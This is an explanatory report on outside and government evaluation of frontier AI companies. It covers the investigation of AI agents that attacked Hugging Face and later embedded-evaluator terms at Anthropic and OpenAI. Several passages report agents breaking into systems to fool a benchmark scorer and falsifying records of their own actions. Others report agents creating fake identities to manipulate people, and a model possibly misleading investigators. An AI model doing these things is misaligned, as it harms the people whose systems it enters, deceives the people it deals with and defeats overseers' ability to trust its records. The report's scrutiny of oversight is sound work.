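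OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behavior. Wijk and colleagues reported that it had. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which led many agents to look for ways to cheat. This is useful to know, but including that question and excluding training gave readers a better explanation of the test's flaws than of the model's.

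OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days and then asked them back twice. Each time, they had more to work with:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

After the July visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI said that collecting everything would take substantial extra time and invited them back to continue with what they had.

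In early August the investigators sampled 100 messages that agents had sent one another. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much more complete set of transcripts.

The new transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until their last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Jackson and Ford quoted Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. If OpenAI had published the July report in full, the public would have received a much less complete account than the redacted report gave it in August.

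The investigators could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

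### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers what was missing, and they used the redaction summary statement to cover anything they could not agree on. In that statement, they report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

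Several redactions are visible in the text. OpenAI removed some context about how the unreleased model had been trained and used, and some figures about the transcripts. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with brackets. In one case they left out an agent's reasoning because it was not among the 30 quotations and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

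The investigators also estimated how much activity was missing from their transcripts because the agents' computing environments had been reset. Their method gave 7.5%, but they thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI had them remove their reasons for the change, so readers can't check whether the lower figure is better. The redaction probably did not make the conclusion less reliable, because the investigators had also traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, which independently suggests that little was missing.

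OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response. In June, by contrast, METR had said explicitly that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report. Some of the August edits may have been improvements, since OpenAI knew more about its own systems. But the redaction summary statement covers only deleted information, so readers cannot tell from it whether the investigators toned down a criticism.

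Wijk and colleagues wrote that they worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this worry affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims.

The investigators' statement also covers only information "important to our conclusions." Those conclusions answered seven agreed questions, none of which was about training. Missing information about how OpenAI trained the unreleased model could therefore be unimportant to their conclusions but essential to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's next product will behave the same way.

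### Whether the investigation was independent

Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for bringing in respected researchers but objected that a company with strong incentives of its own "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw." Cotra herself argued that the public should not have to depend on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

Some online critics went further and argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it. One thought the investigators should have demanded records from before the agreed period and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Others defended the investigators, pointing out that OpenAI had let them return twice and that questions about the causes of the behavior were outside the agreed scope.

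If the evaluators had withdrawn, they would have drawn attention to the restrictions, but the public would have been left with OpenAI's own 37-page report as the only account from inside the company. That report left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Wijk and colleagues did not publish the prompt either, but they reported that it clearly told agents to use only the intended method.

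The outside investigators also corrected the public explanation of the attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the benchmark's answers, as most people had assumed. They already had a way to produce the answers. Platformer's columnist acknowledged having repeated the wrong explanation since July.

Companies often cite trade secrets as the reason for limiting what outsiders see. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, disputes this, pointing out that the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders get access to those systems. However, nuclear and aviation inspectors usually have legal powers, whereas METR had only an invitation.

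The quality of the next investigation will also depend on how open OpenAI's staff are. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and praised their openness. Staff may be more cautious next time, now that OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact.

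## Embedded evaluators and government testers: the newer terms

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and needed its agreement for every extra visit. By the end of 2026, METR had staff working inside Anthropic, and four organizations had agreed to send people into OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* work at a company for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's. They can publish without the company's approval, which OpenAI's 2025 terms did not allow, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence from the reports.

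### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signers pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

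As Anthropic describes it, the accord asks for less than the two chief executives had promised. A company could plausibly comply by hiring one firm to test one finished model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's later program might well satisfy the accord but fell short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI's announcement of the program mentioned the accord but not the promise.

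The difference matters because some dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. An outsider who receives a finished model a few days before its release learns little about the dangers during development or the risks of internal use.

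The companies promised to embed evaluators before anyone had settled what embedding involved. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Four days later OpenAI published its own preferences. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) counted four areas of work and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

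### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that it cannot veto the results.

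Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both see a company's daily work, but a bank examiner has legal powers and reports in confidence to a regulator, which can order the bank to change. METR's staff have no such powers, but they can tell the public what they think, which a bank examiner normally can't.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Because METR mainly studies loss of control, SecureBio is more likely than METR to discover that a Claude model could coach a beginner through dangerous laboratory work, but it seems to have a weaker right to publish that finding.

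Accenture's position is also awkward, because it has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than a nonprofit that takes no payment. Its main business includes helping other companies adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

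### How much a narrow redaction can remove

METR's first two reports under the new access came out on 5 November. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. It states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

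Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland summarized the findings in a letter to a House of Commons committee (White, 2026). Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is fairly narrow, but it covers almost everything in a report on whether research at a company has sped up. The evaluator has to describe what the researchers tried and how quickly it worked, which is exactly what a competitor would want to know. The same reason would justify removing very little from a report on whether a model lies to its users, so the effect of a redaction clause depends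 heavily on what the evaluator is studying.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly safety. Amodei had called for companies to slow down, and publishing a faster way to build AI would work against that. But the redactions also protected the company's commercial position, as White's letter acknowledged, and outsiders cannot tell how many Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. An independent scientist with the same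 data might have reached a different conclusion, which makes these redactions more serious than the ones METR had reported before.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had raised this problem six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Investors accept an accountant's short opinion on a company's books because accountants share detailed rules for reaching that opinion. AI evaluators do not yet have such rules, so readers need to see the evidence as well as the opinion.

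Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information either. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in confidence, so Anthropic could have offered the information without telling its competitors.

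METR's other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the company's models as of 15 July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms, METR would have needed OpenAI's written approval to publish a disagreement like this. Still, the review appeared 113 days after 15 July, too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models in the summer.

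### OpenAI's terms for four organizations

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, each with its own subject:

| Organization | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and correct training | Lessons as the work progresses |
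| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior | An assessment, with a second one planned on monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | One report |

OpenAI agreed to give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the project. These include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

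Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the terms. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, and can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace.

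Transluce wrote that this access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and chosen credible partners. Apollo Research had called for employee-equivalent access in September. In November it accepted a narrower arrangement, which it describes as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. Transluce likewise expects broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not agreed on the details.

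OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come in and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will read a company's source code. But if OpenAI has the same power over METR's team, it could decide whether to readmit Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR and whose chats with the three dismissed researchers reportedly figured in their dismissal.

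Goodfire's role resembles a contractor's, since its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz also thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, and he passed on a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it would be more valuable on its own. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but it is still awkward for an independent evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

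Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. An unreleased model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and this rule would keep results about a model like that out of a public report. OpenAI can fairly say that these results would reveal unannounced work to competitors. But the public is exposed to an internal model if it can break into other companies' systems.

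### What staff tell an evaluator

OpenAI has a separate rule for what embedded evaluators learn from talking to employees. Apollo Research can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the terms call this an *attestation*) or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a manager ignored a warning about a model. Apollo could look for the warning in the records it is allowed to see. If it found the warning there, it could rely on that record, subject to redaction. If not, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

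There are good reasons for such a rule, since employees misremember and a casual remark over lunch should not become a company's official position. But asking for confirmation tells OpenAI that somebody has talked about the subject, and in a small team the managers could probably guess who. After the October dismissals, an employee with something serious to report might prefer to say nothing. Apollo would then have no refusal to disclose, because it would not have known what to ask.

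### The terms compared

The supplier terms that OpenAI published in 2025 are the natural starting point for a comparison:

| | OpenAI supplier terms, 2025 | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for OpenAI | Employee-like access for six staff | Selected tests of alignment, with more access on request | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
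| Who approves publication | OpenAI, in writing | METR | Transluce, except for internal-only models | Apollo, except for unconfirmed staff conversations |
| Grounds for redaction | None stated in the excerpts | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Delay | No deadline for OpenAI's answer | First reports came three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for delay | OpenAI can ask for delay |
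| May the evaluator report a refusal? | No stated right | Yes, and whether findings depended on missing material | Yes, including refused requests for access | Yes, including refused confirmations |

The clearest improvement is in the last row. METR had been reporting redactions for some time, but OpenAI's 2025 excerpts gave evaluators no right to do so. Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the project.

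A right to report refusals also gives the company a reason not to refuse. If OpenAI declined to show Transluce a set of safety tests, readers would see it in the report and might assume the worst. This works better for access than for redactions, because a reader can understand "OpenAI would not show us these tests" without knowing any secrets, while it's much harder to say something informative about a deleted paragraph.

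Delaying publication is easiest to defend when the company can fix what the evaluator found. Computer security researchers routinely give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it, because early publication would help attackers. The same practice would make sense if Transluce discovered a way around a safeguard. But if an evaluator concludes that OpenAI tested a model too little before releasing it, attackers couldn't use that finding, and waiting would only mean that more people used the model before they heard the criticism.

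### When the company releases the model anyway

None of these arrangements changes who decides on a release. An evaluator whose advice the company rejects is in much the same position as the tester in the hypothetical case, except that it can say publicly that it disagrees.

METR is in the strongest position at Anthropic. If it thought a release was unsafe, it could publish that conclusion without approval and say whether Anthropic had removed the evidence for it. Anthropic could still remove the test results, so the public might see a serious warning with little supporting evidence and a confident reply from the company. Readers would then have to decide whom to believe, and METR's reputation would matter a great deal.

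Unlike the hypothetical tester, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can delay a release. Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that does not resolve them.

Timing weakens this route because Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, so a model released in December would be public before the committee had the report. Transluce is also reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests, not recommending whether to release a particular model. Its findings could still help the committee, for example by showing that a test OpenAI relied on does not detect deception, but the directors would have to decide what that meant for a release.

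Apollo could publish an unfavorable conclusion at the end of one of its two stages. OpenAI agreed not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. This restricts the company, but an unfavorable finding about an unreleased model will usually also contain confidential information, so OpenAI could often give an acceptable reason for removing the evidence.

Transluce's full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce does not mention a public authority among the recipients. An evaluator who wanted to show a regulator the redacted evidence would therefore have to rely on whistleblower laws, which often do not cover outside evaluators.

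### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. In October 2026, METR set out how it approaches joint work with AI companies when the public may depend on the results to judge the risks. The right to disclose redactions comes from this approach. Besides refusing company money, METR cannot take donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest it could not remove, though it still depends on companies for access to their models.

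METR has also published three proposals for what developers should let it examine: internal incidents and whether training may hide evidence of worse ones, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. Here the evaluator proposes the questions first, whereas usually a company decides what it wants tested and then looks for an evaluator. When OpenAI set the questions for the Hugging Face investigation, it left out training. If a developer accepted only part of a published proposal, anyone could see which part it had rejected.

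The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. If several evaluators did the same, readers could compare the terms of different projects without piecing them together from blog posts. But the standard is voluntary, and documenting poor conditions does not in itself improve them.

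Politics complicates the choice of evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have been criticized for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Critics of that movement might prefer evaluators from large consulting firms, but those firms may have more commercial reasons to avoid offending AI companies.

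### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator, and both have relied mainly on agreements with companies for early access.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. The announcement did not specify what CAISI could publish. That November, CAISI and the UK AI Safety Institute published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after its release. The agreements evidently allowed some publication, but this case does not show what would have happened if the institutes had opposed the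 release.

CAISI can test publicly downloadable models without the developer's cooperation. In 2025 it published a sharply critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had no early access to lose, and the US government had little reason to protect a foreign competitor, so the report is weak evidence of how openly CAISI would criticize an American company that had given it a model in confidence.

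The British institute has published an embarrassing incident report on one of its own cybersecurity tests. During the test, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people, according to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. The institute was free to describe its own mistake, but a finding about a company's unreleased model also involves the company's secrets.

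Public-records law does little to make this information available. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from companies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence or would harm commercial interests. A journalist who asked either institute for its results on an unreleased model would probably get very little.

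Government testers can tell other parts of government much more than outside evaluators can. CAISI's duties include working with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so an official there can send a worrying result to another agency as an ordinary part of the job. A METR researcher who did the same with a company's confidential information could be breaking a contract. METR receives funding from the British institute and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods, but neither relationship by itself allows it to pass on what a company has told it in confidence.

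METR can brief lawmakers on what is already public. Its president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents on 30 September. METR published the full written testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), so it contained nothing that METR wasn't free to tell everyone.

An overruled federal tester also has better legal protection than most private testers. US law protects federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They can take confidential material to their agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff. Giving a company's trade secrets to the press is much riskier, because the law does not protect public disclosure of information that a statute specifically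 forbids employees to reveal.

The US government has released little about how its current testing works. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

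In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what the government looks for in a model or what result would lead it to object. If a company released a model against a federal tester's advice, other officials would probably know about the warning, but the public would learn of it only if the government or the company published it or somebody leaked it.
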